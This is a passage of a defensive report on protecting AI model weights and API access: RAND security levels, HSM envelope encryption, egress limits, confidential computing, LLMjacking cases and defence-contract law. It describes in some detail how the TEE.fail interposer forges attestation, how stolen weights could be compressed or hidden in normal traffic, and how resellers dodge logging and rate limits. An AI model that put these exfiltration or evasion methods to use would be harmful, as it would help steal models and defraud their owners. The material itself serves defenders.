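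In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that organizations can now use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. But these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

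In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the framework to the methods developers use to improve their models (*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). They found 44 ways to steal this knowledge, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. NIST has released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

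### Two-person control and insiders

RAND counts one known leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders, much as it would to an organization that runs a model on its own premises.

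Two confirmed leaks are weak evidence that theft is rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

Two-person control is meant to stop a single employee from leaking a model. The agencies ask for both "two-person control" and "two-person integrity" without defining either. In US military use, the terms overlap heavily. Both mean that nobody handles the protected material alone, and that each person knows enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

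At the helicopter repair company, one administrator might request a copy of the fine-tuned weights, and the head of cybersecurity would have to approve it. The company shouldn't require two people for every use of the weights, though. If the server restarted after a power cut at night, technicians would have no system until two people arrived. The company could let the server load the weights automatically and require two people only to export them or change the software that reads them.

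This protection fails if an administrator can get around the approval software, for example by opening the disk directly. RAND warns about such bypasses. At SL3, it recommends giving even authorized users only a narrow interface that accepts a question and returns an answer. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time can reveal the whole model if someone calls it often enough.

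### How an HSM protects a 140-gigabyte file

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is far more than an ordinary hardware security module (HSM) can hold, so the agencies' advice to store weights "using an HSM" probably refers to envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the HSM, encrypts the first.

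1. The server generates a random 32-byte data key and uses it to encrypt the weights.
2. The server sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the device.
3. The server stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable data key.
4. When the server next needs the model, it proves its identity to the HSM and sends the encrypted data key. The HSM checks the server's permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.
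5. The server decrypts the weights into its memory and erases the data key again.

The HSM handles only 32 bytes, so it doesn't slow the server down. To change the master key, the organization has to re-encrypt only the data key, not the 140 gigabytes. The HSM can also log every request, so a request for the key at 3 a.m. could raise an alarm.

An intruder who controls the server can still request the data key from the HSM, as the server does, or copy the weights from memory once the server has decrypted them.

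RAND proposes a device similar to a hardware security module that would hold the weights themselves and run the model inside a tamper-proof case. It would return answers but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left several problems unsolved, such as how to copy weights between devices when an organization needs more capacity.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

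An intruder who reaches the readable weights still has to get them out. Their size makes them unusually easy to defend at this stage, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on input from 21 security experts. Nobody can memorise the weights or pass them on in conversation, and a very large transfer is hard to hide.

Copying a 140-gigabyte file takes 3.1 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit per second, it takes 13 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

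The thief may not need the full file. Models often still work well with only four bits per weight, so RAND advises defenders to assume that thieves will compress the weights this way before stealing them. This shrinks the 70-billion-weight model to 35 gigabytes. An organization that fine-tunes an open-weight model often leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in a small add-on file called an adapter. The adapter, which is the only part that isn't already public, might take up only 100 megabytes.

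| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy, 140 GB | Compressed copy, 35 GB | Adapter, 100 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 3.2 days | 13 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 40 years | 10 years | 10 days |

The last limit is an example RAND gives for a server on which researchers can run their own code. It is workable for text, which is very compact. If the helicopter company's technicians ask 500 questions a day and each answer is 2,000 bytes, the answers total one megabyte a day, or about 42 kilobytes an hour on average. The company would have to send pictures of manual pages from a different machine, and move backups of the weights over a separate route that somebody supervises.

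A large public service can't use such a low limit. If it sends a million answers of this size each day, or two gigabytes, a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary answers could send out all 140 gigabytes in 70 days without increasing the daily total. The service would have to examine the content of its outgoing traffic as well as the amount. RAND's experts heatedly debated these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and likely to severely disrupt legitimate use.

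Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The measures for this model, which the company calls its ASL-3 standard, include more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorize access to the weights. Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as "preliminary". The system can block unusual traffic that could be a theft. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

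Introducing the limits also forced Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, so they roughly correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The 2024 guidance does not recommend limiting how much data can leave the network. The agencies recommend firewalls with allow lists, but these only control where data can go, so a thief could still send the weights through an approved connection. A traffic limit is cheaper than many of the measures the agencies do recommend, and a small company could set one on an ordinary firewall. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce the limit, for example with a low-capacity cable, because an intruder with administrator rights could change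 a software setting.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

A server has to decrypt a model's weights before using them, because the GPU multiplies the weights by other numbers and would produce nonsense if they were still encrypted. There are ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, but they are usually far too slow for a large language model.

Confidential computing is meant to stop even the machine's administrators from reading the decrypted weights. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a virtual machine can run. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the host's operating system from reading it. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can join this protected area. The GPU then blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory, and the system encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the virtual machine.

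The owner of the weights also needs to know that the protection is switched on. In a process called attestation, the processor creates a report describing the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The owner's key server checks the signature and the software, and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights. An intruder who had taken over the host could not get the key just by requesting it.

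Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights if an attacker can exploit a flaw to take over the inference server inside the protected area, because that server can read them. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else.

The slowdown is fairly small for language models. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 card, it was below 7 percent for most typical requests and close to zero for large models with long texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the card. The weights are sent to the card once, when the model starts, and after that the data sent back and forth is mostly short pieces of text.

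RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although GPU versions were not yet ready for everyday use in mid-2024. RAND also required the protected area to withstand physical attacks, which GPU versions at the time did not.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how much that requirement matters. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, places a small device called an interposer between a computer's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data they exchange. The researchers built the device from ordinary electronic parts for under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

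The attack works because Intel and AMD use deterministic memory encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker who sees an encrypted pattern recur can learn what it stands for. Intel (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that translates encrypted data back into readable data.

The researchers used this method to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that the protection is on when it is off. An owner who trusted the forged report would send the decryption key to the attacker. NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine, so the researchers could also undermine attestation for its GPUs and run AI workloads without protection (The Hacker News, 2025). Two similar attacks had become public a few weeks earlier, but they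 worked only on an older type of memory.

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix, according to SC Media.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a well-guarded cloud data centre, where few people could open a server and insert a device under its memory. It is much less reassuring if the model's owner doesn't trust whoever runs the machine, which is one of the main reasons to use confidential computing. A developer that ships a secret model to a customer should assume a determined customer could extract the weights.

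### What leaks through side channels

A computer's power use and calculation times vary with the operations it performs, and its circuits emit faint radio waves. An attacker who measures these signals may be able to work out what the machine is processing. Governments have worried about these radio emissions for decades and call the subject TEMPEST.

Side channels are usually slow, which makes them a greater danger to keys than to weights. At one bit per second, a spy could collect a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, while 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 35,000 years. RAND cites experiments in which researchers recovered encryption keys from a computer's sound or radio emissions. A spy with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, so limiting outgoing traffic would help here too.

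The agencies give no examples of side-channel protection. RAND's SL4 measures mostly concern where to keep the machines that hold the weights. These machines should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. At SL5, an organization also adds random noise and delays to its outside connections. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how practical side-channel attacks are, so most organizations should defend against easier attacks first.

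### Whose secret the weights are

How much of this protection an organization needs depends on what a thief would gain. RAND leaves public models out of its framework because, once anyone can download a model, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it".

| What the organization runs | Do the weights need to stay secret? | Does it matter if someone alters them? |
|---|---|---|
| An unmodified open-weight model | No | Yes |
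| An open-weight model with private fine-tuning | Yes, for the fine-tuned part | Yes |
| A developer's closed model on the organization's own premises | Yes, mainly for the developer's sake | Yes |

If the helicopter company runs an unmodified open-weight model, it has no reason to buy an HSM for the weights. It still has to prevent tampering by controlling who can write to the file and comparing its hash with the approved version each time the server starts. RAND's levels don't help much in choosing these measures because they cover theft and mostly leave out tampering.

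Once the company fine-tunes the model on its manuals, the new weights are private and need at least as much protection as the manuals. Putting the weights in an isolated vault does little good if a thief can copy all 40,000 pages of the manuals from an ordinary file server.

A customer that runs a closed model protects secret weights that belong to the developer. If the weights leak, the developer loses its investment, and whoever obtains them can remove the model's safeguards. The customer loses much less, so it may spend too little on security unless the contract sets a standard. The agencies don't discuss this conflict of interest.

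For most deploying organizations, the advice on weights is therefore excessive. Staffing needs also rise quickly with the level of protection. RAND's SL3 requires a security team of at least 24 people, which would be 8 percent of the helicopter company's staff, and SL4 requires about 100, a third of the company. RAND also says that smaller organizations are usually better off using established security products than building their own. The 2024 guidance does not make clear that such an organization can skip the vault but still needs the hash check.

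Other experts worry that security is far too weak against states. RAND wrote in a 2024 report that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Nevo, the report's lead author, has since called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5, and warns that AI will also make less wealthy attackers more dangerous. On 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

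These writers focus mainly on the developers of the most advanced models, but their argument also applies to a customer that holds one. The agencies wrote their advice mainly for organizations that foreign states are likely to attack, yet most of the measures they recommend would not stop a state's ordinary operations. A customer and a developer could agree on a RAND security level in their contract and have outside experts check that the customer meets it before the weights arrive. If the customer can't afford that level, it can leave the weights with the developer and use the model through an API.

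## Stolen credentials and hijacked AI services

A customer that uses a model through an API has no weights to protect, but it does have an API key, a secret string that its programs send with each request. The provider bills the key's owner for every request that carries it. Attackers steal these keys, or the cloud logins that can create them, and use the models at the owner's expense or sell the access. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

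Most of the known victims were customers of hosted services, which the 2024 guidance doesn't cover. But an organization that runs the AI system itself faces a similar threat. Someone with a stolen login to its model server could read internal documents and use up its GPU time. The agencies' measures on logins, logs and alerts apply to both situations.

### From one stolen login to a resale market

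In *LLMjacking*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig, Brucato (2024) described an early case. Attackers used a 2021 flaw in Laravel, a popular framework for building websites, to break into a server and steal cloud credentials. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. It checked what each account was allowed to do and, where possible, whether the account kept logs of prompts. Brucato also found signs of a proxy, a program that would let buyers use many stolen accounts without seeing the keys.

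Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day:

500 thousand tokens a minute × $0.016 per thousand × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

This is a hypothetical worst case, in which the attacker uses Anthropic's Claude 2 at its maximum rate all day in four cloud regions. In a follow-up that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests by attackers over several months of monitoring, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024.

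Later that month, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to make illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and names four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members created the tools, others sold them to customers at various prices, and the customers made sexual images, often of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images. A court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation, but no court appears to have ruled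 on the allegations.

By 2026, reselling stolen access had become a specialized business. The most recent large report, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), was published on 2 November and draws on incidents that its Mandiant unit investigated in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some criminals break into accounts, while others run "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool stolen access and resell it. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

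*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. Several victims had never used their cloud provider's AI services. The attackers switched the services on, so a company can be at risk even if it has no AI project.

Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial or legal interest in the subject. Sysdig sells cloud security, Google sells cloud services and Mandiant's help after an attack, and Microsoft was making its case in court. These companies choose which incidents to publish, so their figures show how expensive a bad case can be but not how common such cases are.

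A team of three developers in Mexico wrote on Reddit that a compromised Gemini API key had cost them $82,000 in two days, when they normally spent about $180 a month (Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*).

### Logins, permissions and keys

The NSA and its partners ask for phishing-resistant multifactor authentication (MFA). With ordinary MFA, an employee often types a password and then a six-digit code. A fake login page can capture both and pass them to the real site before the code expires. A phishing-resistant method uses a security key or passkey, which proves the employee's identity only to the site where they registered it. A fake page has a different address, so it gets nothing an attacker can use.

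MFA would not have stopped all of these thefts. API keys normally work without it because a program can't touch a security key every time it sends a request. A stolen session token, which keeps a user logged in from one page to the next, also bypasses MFA because the user has already passed the check. MFA is still valuable for the control panel where administrators create keys and raise spending limits, since a thief with only a password can't get in.

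An organization also has to decide what each login or key can be used for. The agencies recommend role-based access control or, preferably, attribute-based access control where feasible. With role-based control, permissions depend on a person's job. At the helicopter repair company, technicians might be allowed to ask the model questions, while administrators could also replace it. Attribute-based control takes more facts into account, so a technician might be able to search the manuals for one type of aircraft, but only from a company computer and during a shift.

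Attribute-based rules are especially useful for keys. A rule could limit a key to one model and to requests from the company's own server. Someone who found that key on a public website couldn't use it from any other machine. But the rules depend on accurate records. If nobody updates the shift list, technicians may lose access in the middle of a repair.

The agencies recommend that administrators use multifactor authentication and privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administrative work. Administrators read email and browse the web on a different machine, so malware in an email attachment can't take over a session used to change the model's settings. A separate workstation doesn't protect against a key that leaked somewhere else, unless the system also refuses administrative commands from any other computer.

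A case from May 2026 shows why the lifetime of an access key matters. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, described an attacker who had obtained a long-term key, according to Business Standard (2026). The cloud service at first blocked the attacker from its AI models, but the attacker then gained wider permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

A key that expires after an hour will probably be useless by the time a thief finds it in old code. The 2024 guidance doesn't call for short-lived keys, although the agencies suggest a credential management system, which can issue and replace them automatically. Short lifetimes are not enough by themselves, because an attacker who steals a fresh key can do a lot in two minutes. They also don't help if the attacker can create new keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes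 an attacker in Google's report who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round limits on the number of requests. An ordinary program should therefore have no permission to create accounts or change its own access.

### What to record

The agencies want organizations to log "inputs, outputs, intermediate states, and errors" and to monitor the model's architecture and settings for unauthorized changes.

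A company may wrongly think it already has such logs. In the case Brucato studied, the cloud provider's standard log recorded calls to a model, but not the prompts or answers. The customer had to turn on a separate setting to record those. The attackers checked that setting, and the makers of one proxy program state that it won't use an Amazon key if logging is on. Full logging may therefore deter some resellers. But an intruder with enough permissions could turn it off, so any change to the logging settings should raise an alert, and copies of the logs should go to a separate system the intruder can't reach.

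Intermediate states are the hardest item on the list, and the agencies don't define them. If they mean the numbers a model calculates on its way to an answer, the files are enormous. A model with 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192, at two bytes per number, produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

even if the organization keeps only one vector for each layer. At 500 questions a day, with 1,000 tokens for each question and answer, the helicopter company would have to store about 655 gigabytes a day. That is more than four times the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hardly anybody could make sense of the numbers afterwards, and a customer of a hosted model usually can't get them at all.

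On a more practical reading, the organization should record the steps between question and answer, such as which manual pages the search program found and which tools an agent used. These records are small, and an investigator can read them.

Prompt logs also contain any secrets that employees type in, so the agencies want organizations to encrypt the logs. Protecting privacy can make abuse harder to detect. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure monitors prompts and answers for abuse, but customers with confidential or legally regulated data can apply to have this monitoring modified.

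An organization can reduce the conflict by letting its security staff see the time, account, length and error code of every request, but requiring them to record a reason before opening the text. Staff can often detect LLMjacking from the number of requests alone.

### What the warning signs can reveal

The 2024 guidance names several signs that something may be wrong. All of them also have innocent explanations.

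| Sign | What it may reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift (inputs gradually differ from those the system was tested on) | Somebody is using the system for a new purpose | A new type of aircraft has the same effect, and a careful thief asks ordinary questions |
| Rapid or repetitive inputs | A program is sending the requests | Scheduled jobs do this too, and an attacker can spread requests over many accounts |
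| Repeated probing with small variations | Somebody is using the answers to find the model's limits or copy it | Authorized testers work this way, and a patient attacker leaves days between attempts |
| Errors | Somebody is testing what a stolen key can do | A faulty program produces errors as well |
| Configuration changes | Somebody has tampered with the system or turned off its logs | Planned updates look similar, and a backdoor already in the weights changes no settings |

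The agencies write that drift and repetitive inputs "could be signs of model compromise or automated compromise attempts". Drift is a change in what people send to the model, so it is weak evidence that someone has altered the model itself. Staff could check for tampering more directly by comparing the model file's hash with the approved version's and asking the model the same test questions every day.

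Harmful content is also an unreliable sign of stolen access. Microsoft's complaint describes three users of the stolen access who did not appear to make anything that broke the company's rules, so a filter for forbidden images would have missed them.

The agencies also recommend user and entity behaviour analytics, software that learns what is normal for each person, program and machine and raises an alert when one of them departs from it. The Mexican developers' spending, more than 400 times the usual monthly amount within two days, would have been an obvious anomaly. Sysdig advises companies to have their security and finance teams review unexpected AI spending, because the bill may be the earliest evidence of a break-in.

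### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate monitoring system has the same problem with rare attacks as the pickle scanners. Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alert in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the day's alerts take 84 hours to review, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

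A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose another program examines every flagged request, confirms 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones. About nine true alerts and ten false ones would remain, and an analyst could read them all in an hour and a half.

The service could also apply the detector only where attacks are most likely. Suppose 20,000 of the requests come from new accounts or unfamiliar places, including eight of the ten malicious ones. The detector then raises about 20 false alerts instead of 1,000, but it does not check the other two malicious requests.

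| Method | Malicious requests found, out of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all requests | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector and second check | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Detector on 20,000 riskier requests | 7.9 | 20 | 28% |
| Riskier requests and second check | 7.1 | 0.2 | 97% |

As with scanners for model files, the second check helps this much only if it works differently from the first. If both programs tend to flag long prompts, the second might confirm half of the false alerts, leaving 500.

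LLMjacking is usually much easier to detect than ten bad requests among a million, because a thief who sends 200,000 requests in two minutes shows up in a simple count of requests per account. The best rules look for events that almost never happen legitimately. In a company that doesn't use cloud AI services, for example, nearly any activation of one deserves investigation. Google recommends treating every unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. This rule should produce few false alerts if staff register planned activations in advance.

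### Is a person fast enough?

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about attack tools in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says these tools use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but let attackers work faster and reach more organizations. The agency had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

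Stolen AI access helps pay for such attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight, another security company, found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on forums.

According to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), attackers who use these tools give up stealth for speed. This makes them easier to notice but leaves defenders less time to respond. CISA tells defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

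Whether a person can respond in time depends on what the attacker is taking. At $100,000 a day, a hijacked AI account costs about $69 a minute. If someone closes it within 15 minutes, the company loses about $1,000. If nobody sees the alert until the office opens eight hours later, the loss is about $33,000. A person can act fast enough to prevent a ruinous bill, but only if they are on call when the alert arrives.

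Stolen secrets are a harder case because nobody can take them back. In September 2026, Google reported that attackers had used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026)). Each credential might have given the attackers access to another system.

A program can block an account within seconds, but it will also act on false alerts. If the service with a million requests a day suspended an account for an hour after every alert, it could lock out about 1,000 innocent users a day. An attacker who learned the rule could trigger it to keep real users out.

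A mistaken block may do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos gives the example of someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply (Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Most of the people Zurier quotes work for security vendors, but any organization with a small staff faces this difficulty.

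CISA tells organizations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". This saves the time it takes to find a manager and argue about the consequences, but someone still has to act, even if the incident happens at night. The 2024 guidance calls for a way to "immediately block access" by suspected users and, in a major incident, to cut all inbound connections. The agencies also suggest automating some responses and keeping a human in the loop "where needed", but they don't explain when that is.

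An organization can reasonably automate actions that affect one account and are easy to reverse, and leave anything larger to a person. At the helicopter company, a program could suspend a technician's account after 200 questions in a minute. If the alert was false, the technician would search the manual by hand until somebody restored the account. Shutting down the whole server would stop everyone's searches, so the head of cybersecurity or a named deputy would make that decision. A hospital whose doctors relied on a model in emergencies would need a tested backup before it let a program block anyone.

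Google recommends spending caps, which are another form of automatic blocking. If the Mexican developers had been able to enforce a cap of $60 a day, ten times their usual spending, the theft would have cost at most $120 over two days.

A budget alert is much weaker than a spending cap because it is sent only after the money is spent. Tom's Hardware describes a Google Cloud customer whose alert arrived the next morning, after A$10,000 in charges. The attacker had used a forgotten public service that added the customer's key to every request, and had also got past a spending cap. An organization should therefore test whether its cap cuts off access. It should also set a separate cap for each project, because a thief who uses up a shared allowance shuts out everyone who depends on it.

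## From voluntary advice to terms in defence contracts

The 2024 guidance is voluntary for US defence suppliers. Congress has since ordered the Defense Department (DoD) to write AI security rules that would bind some of them. The order is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025.

### Whom section 1513 covers

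In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover the finished system and its components, including source code, model weights, data, algorithms, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy.

The standards must be risk-based, so the security should match the harm to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or altered the system. A model that sorts invoices would need less protection than one that looks for missile launchers in satellite images. For the most capable systems, Congress wants protection similar to that of National Security Systems, such as classified networks.

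The rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems under an agreement with the department. The rules should differ by task, so a company that only stores an encrypted copy of the weights should not have to follow rules written for training a model.

These companies differ slightly from the readers of the 2024 guidance. The helicopter repair company from the earlier examples is the kind of supplier the NSA was writing for, but section 1513 probably doesn't cover its AI system, because the company installed the system for its own technicians and the department did not acquire it. If the Army hired the company to run a model that predicts when Army helicopters will need repairs, the new rules would apply to that model.

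Section 1532 of the Act may affect the company sooner. It bans the department from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and firms linked to its funder, High Flyer. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), says the ban extends to work on defence contracts and expects that suppliers will have to certify that they comply. Freshfields treats other Chinese developers' models as banned too, but Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, says the secretary only has to consider restricting them. A supplier should settle this question with its contracting officer before installing an open-weight model.

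### How the framework would enter a contract

The framework will not bind suppliers by itself. The department must first amend its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "take other similar action". Its officials could then put the requirements into contracts.

Congress also wants the department to build on existing programmes where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC sets three levels of security requirements for defence contractors, based on the sensitivity of the government information they handle. To win a contract, a company must reach the level the contract requires. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or is assessed by outside or government assessors.

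A company that falsely claims to meet its security terms can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. According to Freshfields, the Justice Department reached a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to understand and meet them.

CMMC is a less solid foundation than when Congress passed the Act. Its second phase would have required many contractors to be certified by outside assessors from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase in July after government research suggested it would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, adds that there were too few assessors.

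Despite the suspension, contractors still have to meet the underlying security standard, NIST Special Publication 800-171, which the Pentagon enforces through self-assessments and some government checks. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for views on reform, and that over half supported the pause. The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, so they are better evidence of its burden than of its effect on security. In October, a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

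### Orders to the department and the NSA

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the department's own conduct. In it, the U.S. Congress gave the secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address several of the attacks described in earlier sections, including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and "model serialization attacks", which use malicious model files like the pickle files on Hugging Face. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

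The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the armed services committees of Congress by 31 August 2026. Congress asked for an assessment of the AI software that staff use without permission, the risks of models from "foreign countries of concern", and commercial products that could protect AI systems while they run.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the U.S. Congress orders the NSA to develop guidance on defending advanced AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify weaknesses in these technologies and the points in their supply chains that would help an adversary most. It may work with companies and researchers that volunteer, and may provide them with computing resources. Following the guidance would still be voluntary. The NSA must publish it but may do so at a classified level, for selected readers.

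### What had appeared by December 2026

| What Congress ordered | Deadline | Public document found by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security framework (section 1513) | None | No |
| Contract rules (section 1513) | None | No |
| Progress update to Congress (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | No |
| Department-wide policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No |
| Report on current practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No |
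| NSA guidance on theft and sabotage (section 6601) | None | No |

The department may have met some of these deadlines without saying so publicly. The update and the report go to congressional committees, which don't have to publish them, and the NSA's guidance could be classified. Even so, suppliers can't prepare for the requirements until they can read them.

Some public documents cover parts of the same subject. In July 2025, five months before the Act, the DoD (2025) published a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, including those that contractors run on its behalf. An official must authorize such a system before it is used. The model doesn't need a separate authorization, but the evidence for authorizing the system must include a security assessment of the model. The guide lists possible safeguards and lets each team choose among them, because there is "no one-size-fits-all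 answer" to how much evidence is enough.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 has firmer rules but covers only the use of AI to write software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to code that is critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. These rules could catch some of the flaws a compromised model writes into code, but they aren't a policy for protecting AI systems themselves.

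The closest public document for section 6601 is the September 2026 advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It covers copying a model through an API, but not sabotage or the theft of weights from a developer's own machines.

### The law beside the guidance

| Subject | 2024 guidance | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Check where models come from and list trusted data sources | The framework must cover counterfeit parts and poisoned data |
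| Tampering | Hash and test models, and watch for unauthorized changes | The framework must cover it, but the law names no measures |
| Theft | Encrypt and isolate the weights, and restrict access to them | Protection must match the harm a theft would cause |
| Monitoring | Log inputs, outputs and errors, and alert administrators | Continuous monitoring, with an evaluation of commercial tools |
| Training | Passwords, phishing and data handling | Threats specific to AI, and the development of AI security specialists |
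| Insider threats | Two-person control and monitoring of user behaviour | Risks from the department's own workforce |
| Incident reporting | Cites CISA's goals on notice from suppliers | Reporting procedures, with no time limit in the law |
| Cost-benefit balancing | Each organization compares its risks with its own tolerance | The secretary must weigh security against cost and delay |
| Proof of compliance | None | Left to the contract rules, possibly through CMMC |

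The guidance is much more useful to an engineer who has to secure a server soon, because the law mostly lists subjects that others must still turn into requirements. The law is stronger on training, where the 2024 guidance leaves out the weaknesses specific to AI.

Section 1513's entry on insiders leaves a gap because it mentions only the department's workforce. A supplier's employee may be able to copy a model without anyone in the department noticing. The contract rules could still cover suppliers' staff, since the framework must address theft in general.

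### Why suppliers may spend too little

A supplier doesn't bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose it could cut the yearly risk of theft of a military model from 5 percent to 1 percent by spending an extra $200,000 a year on security. A theft would cost the supplier $2 million in lost business and the department $20 million in lost military advantage.

Supplier's expected saving: 4% × $2 million = $80,000

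Expected saving for both: 4% × $22 million = $880,000

The extra security is well worth buying, but the supplier would lose $120,000 a year if it paid for it alone. The department could pay for it through a higher contract price if it could tell which suppliers had done the work.

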